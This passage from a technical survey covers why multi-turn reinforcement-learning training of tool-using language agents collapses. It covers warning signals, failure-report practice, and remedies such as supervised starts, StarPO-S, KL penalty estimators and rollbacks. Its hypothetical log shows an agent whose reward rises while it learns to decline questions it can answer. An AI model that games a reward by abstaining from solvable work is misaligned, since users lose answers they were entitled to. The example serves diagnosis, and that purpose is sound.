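| Gradient norm | Unstable updates | Usually late: it looked normal during the steady decay that Deng and colleagues observed | Xue and colleagues' stable run also had a few spikes |
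| Probability of correct responses | Lazy likelihood displacement | Began to fall about 60 steps before the sharp decline in Deng and colleagues' run | Nobody has counted false alarms |
| Valid and successful tool calls | Malformed or buggy calls | A rule based on a collapsed run by Du and colleagues would have stopped it eight steps earlier | The share of valid searches barely changed before Deng and colleagues' collapse |
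| Repetition and odd phrasing | Loops and junk text | Odd openings appeared 15 steps before Kevin-32B's junk | Repetition rose from 1.6% to 5.4% in a successful run by Du and colleagues |
| Refusals on questions known to be solvable | Excessive abstention | Nearly total within ten steps in Che and colleagues' models, and no known study has tested it as an alarm | Depends on the prompt and on how the developer selected the questions |

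The share of zero-variance groups is easier to interpret if developers count uniform successes and uniform failures separately. In Du and colleagues' successful run, the share rose because the agent solved more tasks in all eight attempts, while fewer tasks failed in all eight. In a collapse, uniform failures or refusals would increase instead.

Wang and colleagues automatically stopped a run if its reward variance stayed below 10% of the initial level (the average over the first ten iterations) for five iterations, or if success stayed below 1% for five evaluations. The variance rule saves computation, but it would also stop a model that has mastered its training tasks.

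A valid format can be just as misleading on its own, because template collapse can leave the format intact. Developers should record separately whether each tool call is readable, whether it runs, and whether its result is useful.

The best test of an alarm so far comes from Wang, who built a rule for agents trained with his prediction reward. In runs set aside for testing, it detected all three collapses 13 to 73 steps in advance and gave at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. That alarm may have been justified, because the flagged run later turned out to be below the baseline. But three collapses are very few, and a rule that catches only 40% of collapses would catch all three about 6% of the time. The result also applies only to training with this kind of prediction reward.

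Verma gives a longer warning time, 30 to 100 steps before reward visibly breaks down. He bases this on his own runs, not a controlled test. That estimate can't apply to every failure in his book, because he typically sees entropy collapse within the first 20 to 50 steps, and some configuration errors ruin a run on the first step.

### Reading a log in which reward rises

In a hypothetical example, a search agent earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses 2 for a wrong one and gets 0 for "not enough information". Before training, the developer sets aside 200 questions the agent can reliably answer. At each checkpoint, the agent attempts each question twice, once with the option to decline and once without it, with the same passages both times.

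| Step | Average reward | Training questions answered | Accuracy when answering | Solvable questions answered | Forced accuracy on solvable questions | Valid tool calls | Zero-variance groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.48 | 95% | 50% | 98% | 93% | 97% | 15% |
| 50 | −0.35 | 80% | 52% | 88% | 93% | 97% | 13% |
| 100 | −0.18 | 50% | 55% | 61% | 92% | 96% | 14% |
| 150 | −0.07 | 20% | 55% | 26% | 92% | 97% | 29% |
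| 200 | −0.02 | 4% | 50% | 5% | 92% | 96% | 75% |

The agent now answers only 20 of every 1,000 training questions correctly, down from 475, yet its reward rose steadily and then leveled off, as it would if training had gone well. The reward improved because the agent also stopped giving wrong answers, and each wrong answer subtracts twice as much reward as a correct answer adds.

The agent has learned to decline too often. Its coverage of solvable questions fell almost as fast as its coverage of the training questions, whereas an agent that had learned to decline only difficult questions would still answer nearly all the solvable ones. The tool calls remained valid, so broken formatting isn't the cause. Forced accuracy barely changed, so the agent can still answer from the passages, though it may not be able to find them by itself.

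The first clear warning comes at step 50, when coverage of the solvable questions has fallen by ten percentage points, about four times the typical chance variation with 200 questions. The share of zero-variance groups doesn't rise clearly until step 150, when the agent already declines most of the questions it can answer. Che and colleagues' models stopped answering within ten steps, so checking every 50 steps could easily be too infrequent in a real run.

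Penalties on hard questions are the likely cause, because answering loses reward on average when accuracy is below 67%, but the log doesn't establish this. To test it, the developer could repeat the run from step 0 without the reward updates from the hard questions, as Che and colleagues did.

### How developers document failed runs

Verma recommends writing a short report after every failed run, before starting the next one. It should record what changed since the previous run, which measurement moved first and when, the suspected cause, and the attempted fix and its result. It should also list the model, software versions, random seeds and evaluation code. His monitor can fill in much of this when it stops a run.

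Verma applies the method to six coding runs with Qwen3-14B, labelled SW1 to SW6. In SW1, entropy collapsed and responses shrank to about four tokens. For SW2, he changed the clipping method and added a KL penalty, after which entropy stopped collapsing. He points out that he changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't show which one worked.

The later reports are useful because they show that the agent still failed to keep improving after the fix prevented an early collapse in SW2. SW3 had stable entropy but a falling reward, SW4 overfitted to a small set of tasks, and SW5 collapsed. SW6 stayed stable until step 146 but reached a plateau.

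The book also shows why a written account can't replace the original logs. One chapter puts the collapse of SW5 at around steps 18–22, but another uses the same run as an example of a failure that begins after about 80 stable steps. Without the logs, readers can't tell which description is right.

Du and colleagues built a display that links each change in reward to the individual attempts behind it, including how each one ended. They also report the share of attempts they left out of training because of timeouts or failed set-up, which ranged from 2.4% to 7.1% depending on the software that ran the agent. Reporting this share matters because these failures can be mistaken for changes in the model. In one comparison, counting only the tasks that ran shifted the results by 0.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

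Before some experiments finished, Wang also wrote down predictions for them and published digital fingerprints of those predictions, so readers can check that he didn't later change them to fit the results.

### What others need to check a claim

Transcripts from successive checkpoints are the most useful evidence, because very different failures can produce the same summary statistics. In another run by Du and colleagues, all 1,024 attempts ended after one turn, much as they did for Chen and colleagues' collapsed coding agents, but the transcripts showed that the software was using a parser that was incompatible with the model's tool calls. A useful archive would contain complete attempts at the same questions from before, during and after the decline, including the control tokens, because structural collapse is hard to diagnose without them.

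A report should also give the results for every random seed, including those that didn't collapse, because a single run may not show whether a method is prone to collapse. When Wang trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict its observations as a separate task, without a reward for doing so, two of three seeds collapsed. The third gave the best result of any run that trained on real predictions.

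The number of test questions also matters. Verma withdrew a claim that a model trained in a 16-bit format beat a 4-bit version by 6.7 percentage points on a mathematics contest. The claim was based on one seed and 30 problems. Over four seeds, the 4-bit version averaged 52.5% and the 16-bit version 50.0%, a difference well within the uncertainty.

The reward code should include the calculation of advantages, because the algorithm's name leaves out important details. Wang's groups contained four attempts, but the software treated every step of every attempt as a separate sample, giving up to 200 samples per group. An advantage can't exceed 1.5 in size with four samples, but it can reach about 14 with 200. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9, so a reader who assumed one sample per attempt would have badly underestimated the strength of the updates.

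Readers also need to know the exact prompt format and which program runs the agent. Du and colleagues tested the same untrained model with three of these programs, and it solved 64.0%, 62.4% and 57.2% of the same coding problems. If training and evaluation use different prompt formats, a model can seem to lose an ability it still has. Verma therefore records a digital fingerprint of the prompt format after the software has filled in its template.

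Software versions matter because training libraries have different default settings. Verma notes that libraries average the loss over tokens and responses in different ways, so the same recipe can give different results. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, the averaging method often determined whether the summed credit for tool calls was positive or negative. Reporting how closely the sampler and trainer agree also helps. In Du and colleagues' main runs, the correlation between the sampler's and trainer's log-probabilities never fell below 0.989, so a large mismatch is unlikely to explain their results.

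Finally, a report should list failed remedies, with their settings and the step at which each one started, because timing can affect whether a remedy works. Wang's agents avoided collapse when he withdrew the prediction reward during their early improvement, but no remedy worked after a collapse.

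## Which measures prevent collapse, and what do they cost?

A developer can try to prevent collapse by changing the starting model, the training data, the reward or the update rule, or by stopping a run early and returning to a saved checkpoint. Each measure has a drawback, such as extra computation, slower learning or worse performance with unfamiliar tools.

Some remedies target a single mechanism:

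| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating imitation and GRPO | Structural collapse | Two small models solved 19.5–25.75% of test questions, compared with 0–1.5% after GRPO alone | Needs correct solutions, and can hurt performance in unfamiliar tool formats |
| TACA | Misplaced credit for tool calls | Four models gained 1.6–4.6 points | Must store and replay good calls; effect on late decline unknown |
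| CIGPO | Attempts that all earn the same penalty | In one pair of runs, 12% format violations at step 200, compared with 100% | A frozen model must score each passage's usefulness |
| Adaptive refusal rewards | Excessive refusal | No near-total refusal in 90 steps | Needs a success rate for every question in advance |
| Confidence reports | Excessive refusal | One small model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% | The system must withhold weak answers after training |
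| LLDS | Lazy likelihood displacement | One run was stable at step 500, compared with collapse around step 200 | Holds the policy close to its previous version |
| Void-turn filter | Gradient spikes | A 7B model trained with few spikes | Discards whole attempts, and fails if all contain a void turn |
| SEAL | Entropy spikes | Rescued one 1B model, but gains on a 7B model were within noise | Adds a classifier during training |
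| Mismatch corrections | Sampler and trainer disagree | Reduce a known numerical error | Leave lazy likelihood displacement in place |

### Starting from supervised examples

The clearest benefit of a supervised start is that the model can already write valid actions when reinforcement learning begins. In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), an agent called FactAgent can search, record facts from the results, or answer. Reinforcement learning without this start occasionally collapsed, and the agent then wrote garbled actions that the system couldn't run. The researchers never saw this after a supervised start. The supervised start made training more stable, but both versions reached about the same final score.

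Some models don't learn through reinforcement learning without such examples. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies agents that choose tools with more permissions than they need. With GRPO alone, the reward for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 quickly fell to near zero and stayed there. With supervised training first, it rose steadily. The model struggled to write valid tool calls before training, so this looks more like a failure to learn the task than the loss of a working skill.

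Supervised training on examples before reinforcement learning can also keep an agent using its tools. In *ImagineAgent* (2026), an image-understanding model trained only with reinforcement learning called its tools less and less, so the researchers added supervised training first. Without this step, the research agent in *InfoAgent* (2025) made fewer tool calls and repeated more of its queries. *ASTER* (2026) compared several starting points and found that examples with long, frequent tool use led to heavy tool use throughout later training and better results. Training on examples with at least ten calls made InfoAgent more accurate on hard benchmarks, but it often made so many calls that it ran out of context.

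Supervised training before reinforcement learning helps most when the model is unlikely to find a good strategy by itself. In *AdaReasoner* (2026), it added 24.93 points on a visual planning task and 19.82 on jigsaw puzzles for 7-billion-parameter models. According to the same paper, the training examples can limit exploration when their designers don't know the best way to use the tools.

Training a model before reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee stability either. Imitation before GRPO prevented collapse in only one of the two models that Hao and colleagues trained. Kevin-32B also began from a model with extensive earlier training and still produced junk.

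Training agents by imitation may make them generalize less well. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) tested agents on tools whose names were misleading or missing. Agents trained by imitation increasingly called the wrong tools as training went on. Agents trained by reinforcement learning also got worse, but less so, apparently because they relied more on the tools' descriptions. Hao and colleagues similarly found that imitation hurt performance when the call format was unfamiliar. Varying the names and formats in the examples agents imitate might reduce the problem.

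### Discarding, replacing and improving attempts

A developer can discard zero-variance groups and train on a smaller batch, or refill the batch as *DAPO* does. Refilling gives steadier updates, but the amount of sampling rises quickly as more groups have zero variance. On average, the system has to sample twice as many groups if half have zero variance and four times as many if three quarters do. Once an agent refuses almost everything, it can have to sample more than 100 times as many.

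Discarding those prompts also removes any KL penalty on them. Nothing then directly prevents later updates from changing the model's answers to questions it always gets right, so developers should keep testing those questions.

Another option is to search for better attempts. *TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) has the agent try several actions at each turn and continue from the most promising ones. In one setting, the system keeps two partial attempts and tests four candidate actions in total at each turn, which takes about twice as many environment steps as ordinary sampling. Combined with a filter for prompts with varied rewards, the search methods raised success by up to 15 percentage points on Sokoban, Frozen Lake and WebShop. The method needs a way to score unfinished attempts, which is easy in a puzzle but harder in open-ended research.

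### Why near-copies in a batch can be dangerous

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a language model to predict how a tool or computer environment would respond to an agent. The interactions in its training data averaged about 13 turns. Each turn could serve as a separate training sample, with the earlier turns as context and the environment's next response as the target.

Training collapsed quickly when the team used multiple samples from the same interaction. These samples shared long stretches of text, since the context for turn 13 contains almost everything in the context for turn 12. Using only one randomly chosen turn from each interaction prevented the collapse, but left about 12 of every 13 possible samples unused.

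The team relates this collapse to the Echo Trap but gives no figures for it. A batch full of near-copies has little variety for its size and may repeatedly push the model in the same direction. The trained model was a simulator, not an agent, but agent developers also sometimes split attempts into one sample per turn. FactAgent does this too, but its samples overlap less because each contains only the question, the recorded facts and the latest search results.

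### StarPO-S: three changes tested together

Wang and colleagues developed StarPO-S to delay the collapses they saw in the RAGEN experiments. It combines a data filter with changes to the update rule.

The filter selects prompts whose outcomes are uncertain. At each step, the agent makes 16 attempts at each of eight prompts, and the system calculates the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, eight successes in 16 attempts give a standard deviation of 0.5, one success gives 0.24, and 16 identical results give 0. By default, the system keeps the quarter of prompts with the highest standard deviations, so it trains on 32 of the 128 attempts.

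On Frozen Lake with PPO, training without the filter stayed stable for about 100 steps. Keeping 75% of the prompts extended this to 140 steps, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. GRPO benefited only modestly, possibly because it already ignores rewards in zero-variance groups, whereas PPO can still update on errors in its second network's predictions.

The filter shortens the updates but saves no sampling time, because the agent has already made the attempts. It also made little difference on WebShop, where rewards already varied a lot. A fixed share can also be the wrong amount. If six of the eight prompts have varied rewards, keeping a quarter discards four useful ones. The later RAGEN-2 filter avoids this by letting the number of prompts it keeps change.

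The next component is a learned baseline, which PPO computes with a second network. It needs extra memory, and it delayed collapse in only some of the games. *Turn-PPO* (2025) found that PPO reduced the collapses that occurred with GRPO. The paper's version of PPO estimates progress by turn instead of by token. Its clipping rule stops training on a whole turn once an update has changed that turn's probability too much. This version was usually more stable than ordinary PPO.

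The remaining component is asymmetric clipping. The usual rule stops reinforcing a token once its probability reaches 1.2 times its value at sampling. StarPO-S raises that limit to 1.28 but keeps the lower limit at 0.8. If a token starts at 1% and reaches the upper limit in ten successive batches, its probability rises to about 6% under the usual rule and 12% under StarPO-S. Rare choices that succeed can therefore become common faster, before the agent settles on a routine.

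StarPO-S also drops the KL penalty. In separate PPO tests, removing the penalty and raising the upper clipping limit each improved peak success and delayed collapse. Full StarPO-S differs from the original method in several ways, so comparing the two doesn't show how much each change contributed.

StarPO-S made training more stable, but its agent solved only 20.3% of Sokoban puzzles, while a model trained to imitate 1,000 solutions from a search algorithm solved 74.6%. On Frozen Lake, where luck matters more, their success rates were 21.8% and 23%, respectively. When a conventional program can produce good solutions, training a model to imitate them may be the better choice.

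### Rewarding useful steps

More detailed rewards can reduce the number of good steps that training penalizes. FactAgent does this by estimating how useful each recorded fact was. It first groups facts with the same meaning. For each group of facts, it then calculates

usefulness = (correct attempts with the fact + 0.5) ÷ (all attempts with the fact + 1) − share of all attempts that were correct

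Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, and a fact appears in both of them and in one wrong attempt. The fact's usefulness is 2.5 ÷ 4 − 0.25, or +0.375. The agent receives a reward based on this number when it records the fact, and the system passes 20% of that reward back to the search that found the fact.

FactAgent's average score was 51.2% with these rewards and 40.5% without them. However, the rewards can be misleading when every attempt fails, because the formula still gives a fact from three attempts a usefulness of +0.125 even though there is no evidence that it helps. The method also uses more GPU memory and depends on grouping the facts correctly.

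*Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* adjusts the penalties on steps that were probably correct. In the search agents it studied, language broke down when negative advantages persistently outweighed positive ones. Entropy rose, then collapsed. This link gives developers a reason to look for good steps in failed attempts before adding stronger penalties, though it doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the breakdown.

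### When does a KL penalty help?

The KL penalty has a mixed record. When Baronio and colleagues added one to Kevin's training, the reward stopped rising, so they used other methods to keep the model stable. *Training Language Models to Cooperate with Inference-Time Controllers* (2026) used a KL penalty in its multi-turn GRPO recipe, but training could still become unstable after a moderate number of steps. *Reducing Cognitive Overhead in Tool Use via Multi-Small-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) omitted the penalty and reported comparable performance, although its mathematics agents made at most one tool call per attempt by default.

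This is partly because recipes calculate the penalty in different ways, some of which are harmful. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared two formulas in *A Comedy of Estimators*. If r is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, K1 is −ln r and K3 is r − ln r − 1. A recipe can subtract either one from the reward or add it directly to the loss.

The table shows the direct push on a sampled token, before scaling by the coefficient. A useful penalty should raise the token's probability if it has fallen and lower it if it has risen.

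| Formula and place | Probability has fallen to a quarter | Probability has doubled | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Up 1.39 | Down 0.69 | Stable, with the best scores |
| K3 in the loss | Up 3 | Down 0.5 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Down 1 | Down 1 | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | Down 1.61 | Down 0.19 | Partial or complete collapse |

K1 in the loss pushes down every sampled token equally. Over many samples these pushes cancel out, so the penalty adds noise without holding the model near the reference. K3 in the reward is worse because it pushes a token further down after its probability has fallen. In on-policy mathematics training (where attempts come from the current model), K3 in the reward caused collapse at every coefficient tested, from 0.05 to 1. The two stable versions gave better results with smaller coefficients.

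A KL penalty helped most clearly when the training data were out of date. In asynchronous training, the sampler keeps working while the trainer updates the model, so some attempts come from an older policy. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on an arithmetic game, with lag settings of 5, 10 and 20 updates. Training was unstable without a KL penalty, but either of the penalty's stable versions, with a coefficient of 0.005, steadied it. A related test of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems gave a similar result.

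The KL penalty steadied these runs but held back Kevin's learning. The formula probably doesn't explain the difference, since Baronio and colleagues added the penalty to the GRPO loss, where the standard formula is K3. The age of the data may matter more. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, which keeps old attempts closer to what the current model would write, but it may do little about repetition that comes from the model's own recent attempts. The tasks and models also differ, so this explanation needs a direct test.

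Collecting new attempts more often also reduces the use of old data. In the RAGEN experiments, agents learned faster and generalized better when each batch of attempts was used for one update instead of five or ten. This requires more sampling, whereas a KL penalty requires running a reference model and may slow learning.

A penalty can also target only the tokens most likely to cause collapse. *Two is better than one* (2026) trained mathematics models without reference answers, rewarding them for certainty and for agreement between their attempts. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, combining these rewards delayed collapse by about 60 steps compared with using certainty alone. Adding KL-Cov, which applies a KL penalty to a small set of outlier tokens, kept accuracy on school mathematics between 64.9% and 73.0% through step 340. These models used no tools, and their rewards could favor wrong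 answers, so the result may not apply to agents with reliable rewards.

### Cutting off repetition

Stopping an attempt when it starts to loop saves computation and keeps junk out of later turns. The rule could stop the attempt after, say, three identical calls with identical results and no relevant action in between. This is safer than banning all repeated calls, because a coding agent may run the same test after every edit and learn something new each time.

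The developer must also decide how to train on the interrupted attempt. A reward of 0 discourages the loop but can also penalize good searches before it. Leaving the whole attempt out of training protects those searches but doesn't teach the agent to avoid loops. A compromise is to penalize only the repeated part. FactAgent similarly penalizes each repetitive search, but its study doesn't report the effect of that penalty separately.

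A cut-off can still trigger too late if the agent repeats the same reasoning in different words. It also gives the agent no guidance on what to do instead, so the developer should check whether attempts end in useful answers or merely stop sooner.

### When to stop and roll back

Rolling back means restoring an earlier checkpoint and resuming training from it. The checkpoint with the highest reward can be a bad choice because reward often falls only after the damage has begun. In the run that Deng and colleagues plotted in detail, a checkpoint from step 110 would look better by reward than one from step 60 but would already be partly damaged.

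A good choice is therefore the last checkpoint saved before the relevant measurement began a lasting decline. The developer should also restore the optimizer's state, which includes running averages of past gradients, and collect new attempts. Otherwise, the old gradients or data can keep affecting the restored model.

The main drawback of a rollback is lost training. If a developer saves a checkpoint every 50 steps and notices a problem 60 steps after it began, a rollback loses up to 110 steps. Saving checkpoints more often reduces this loss but takes more storage. Training may also collapse again under the same recipe, so the developer usually needs to change the recipe after a rollback.

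### A worked decision: calls continue, but more of them fail

Suppose a mathematics agent calls Python as often as before, but the share of calls that run successfully falls from 69% to 48%. This is close to the decline in *When Credit Turns Against Tools*. The developer should pause the run and make these checks in order:

1. **Run old calls again.** Take 100 calls that worked earlier and run them in the current environment. If they now fail, the software has changed and the model may be fine. Verma similarly advises developers whose reward is stuck at zero to check the program that extracts answers, along with reward variation and the format reward.
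2. **Use the same questions.** Compare an early and a late checkpoint on a fixed set of problems with identical prompts and sampling settings. The latest training batch may just have been harder.
3. **Look at first calls separately.** Suppose 70 of 100 first calls work, and each of the other 30 attempts makes one retry with a 30% chance of success. The overall success rate is about 61%. With three such retries per failed attempt, it is 51%, although the agent's first calls are no worse.
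4. **Read the failed calls.** Missing or misplaced control tokens suggest structural collapse. Well-formed calls with buggy code suggest a problem with the agent's programming or with its credit for using the tool.
5. **Measure accuracy with and without Python.** If accuracy with Python is still improving, the agent may be trying more difficult calculations, and a rollback could do more harm than good.
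6. **Calculate the tool credit.** Check whether training discourages tool-call tokens on average, first with equal weight per token and then with equal weight per trajectory.

Suppose old calls still work, first calls now succeed less often, most failed calls are well-formed but buggy, accuracy with Python is falling, and tool credit is negative only when every token has equal weight. The developer should then return to the last checkpoint before first-call success began its lasting decline. In the published run, accuracy peaked at step 200, so a checkpoint at or shortly before that step would be reasonable.

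The first change to test is giving each trajectory equal weight. This needs almost no extra computation, and negative tool credit was rare when the researchers recalculated the published run with that weighting. The recalculation doesn't prove that the change would prevent the decline, so the developer should continue training two copies from the same checkpoint, with the new weighting in only one and everything else the same.

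Both copies should run for about 300 steps, because the original decline developed between steps 200 and 500. The developer should also watch for repetitive text, since Kevin became more stable after two changes, one of which gave every token equal weight.

If first calls stay reliable only in the copy with the new weighting, the developer can keep the change and repeat the test with other random seeds. If both copies decline, the next test should start from the same checkpoint and add practice on successful calls. If neither declines, the original failure may have been due to chance, and the developer doesn't yet have evidence that the new weighting helps.
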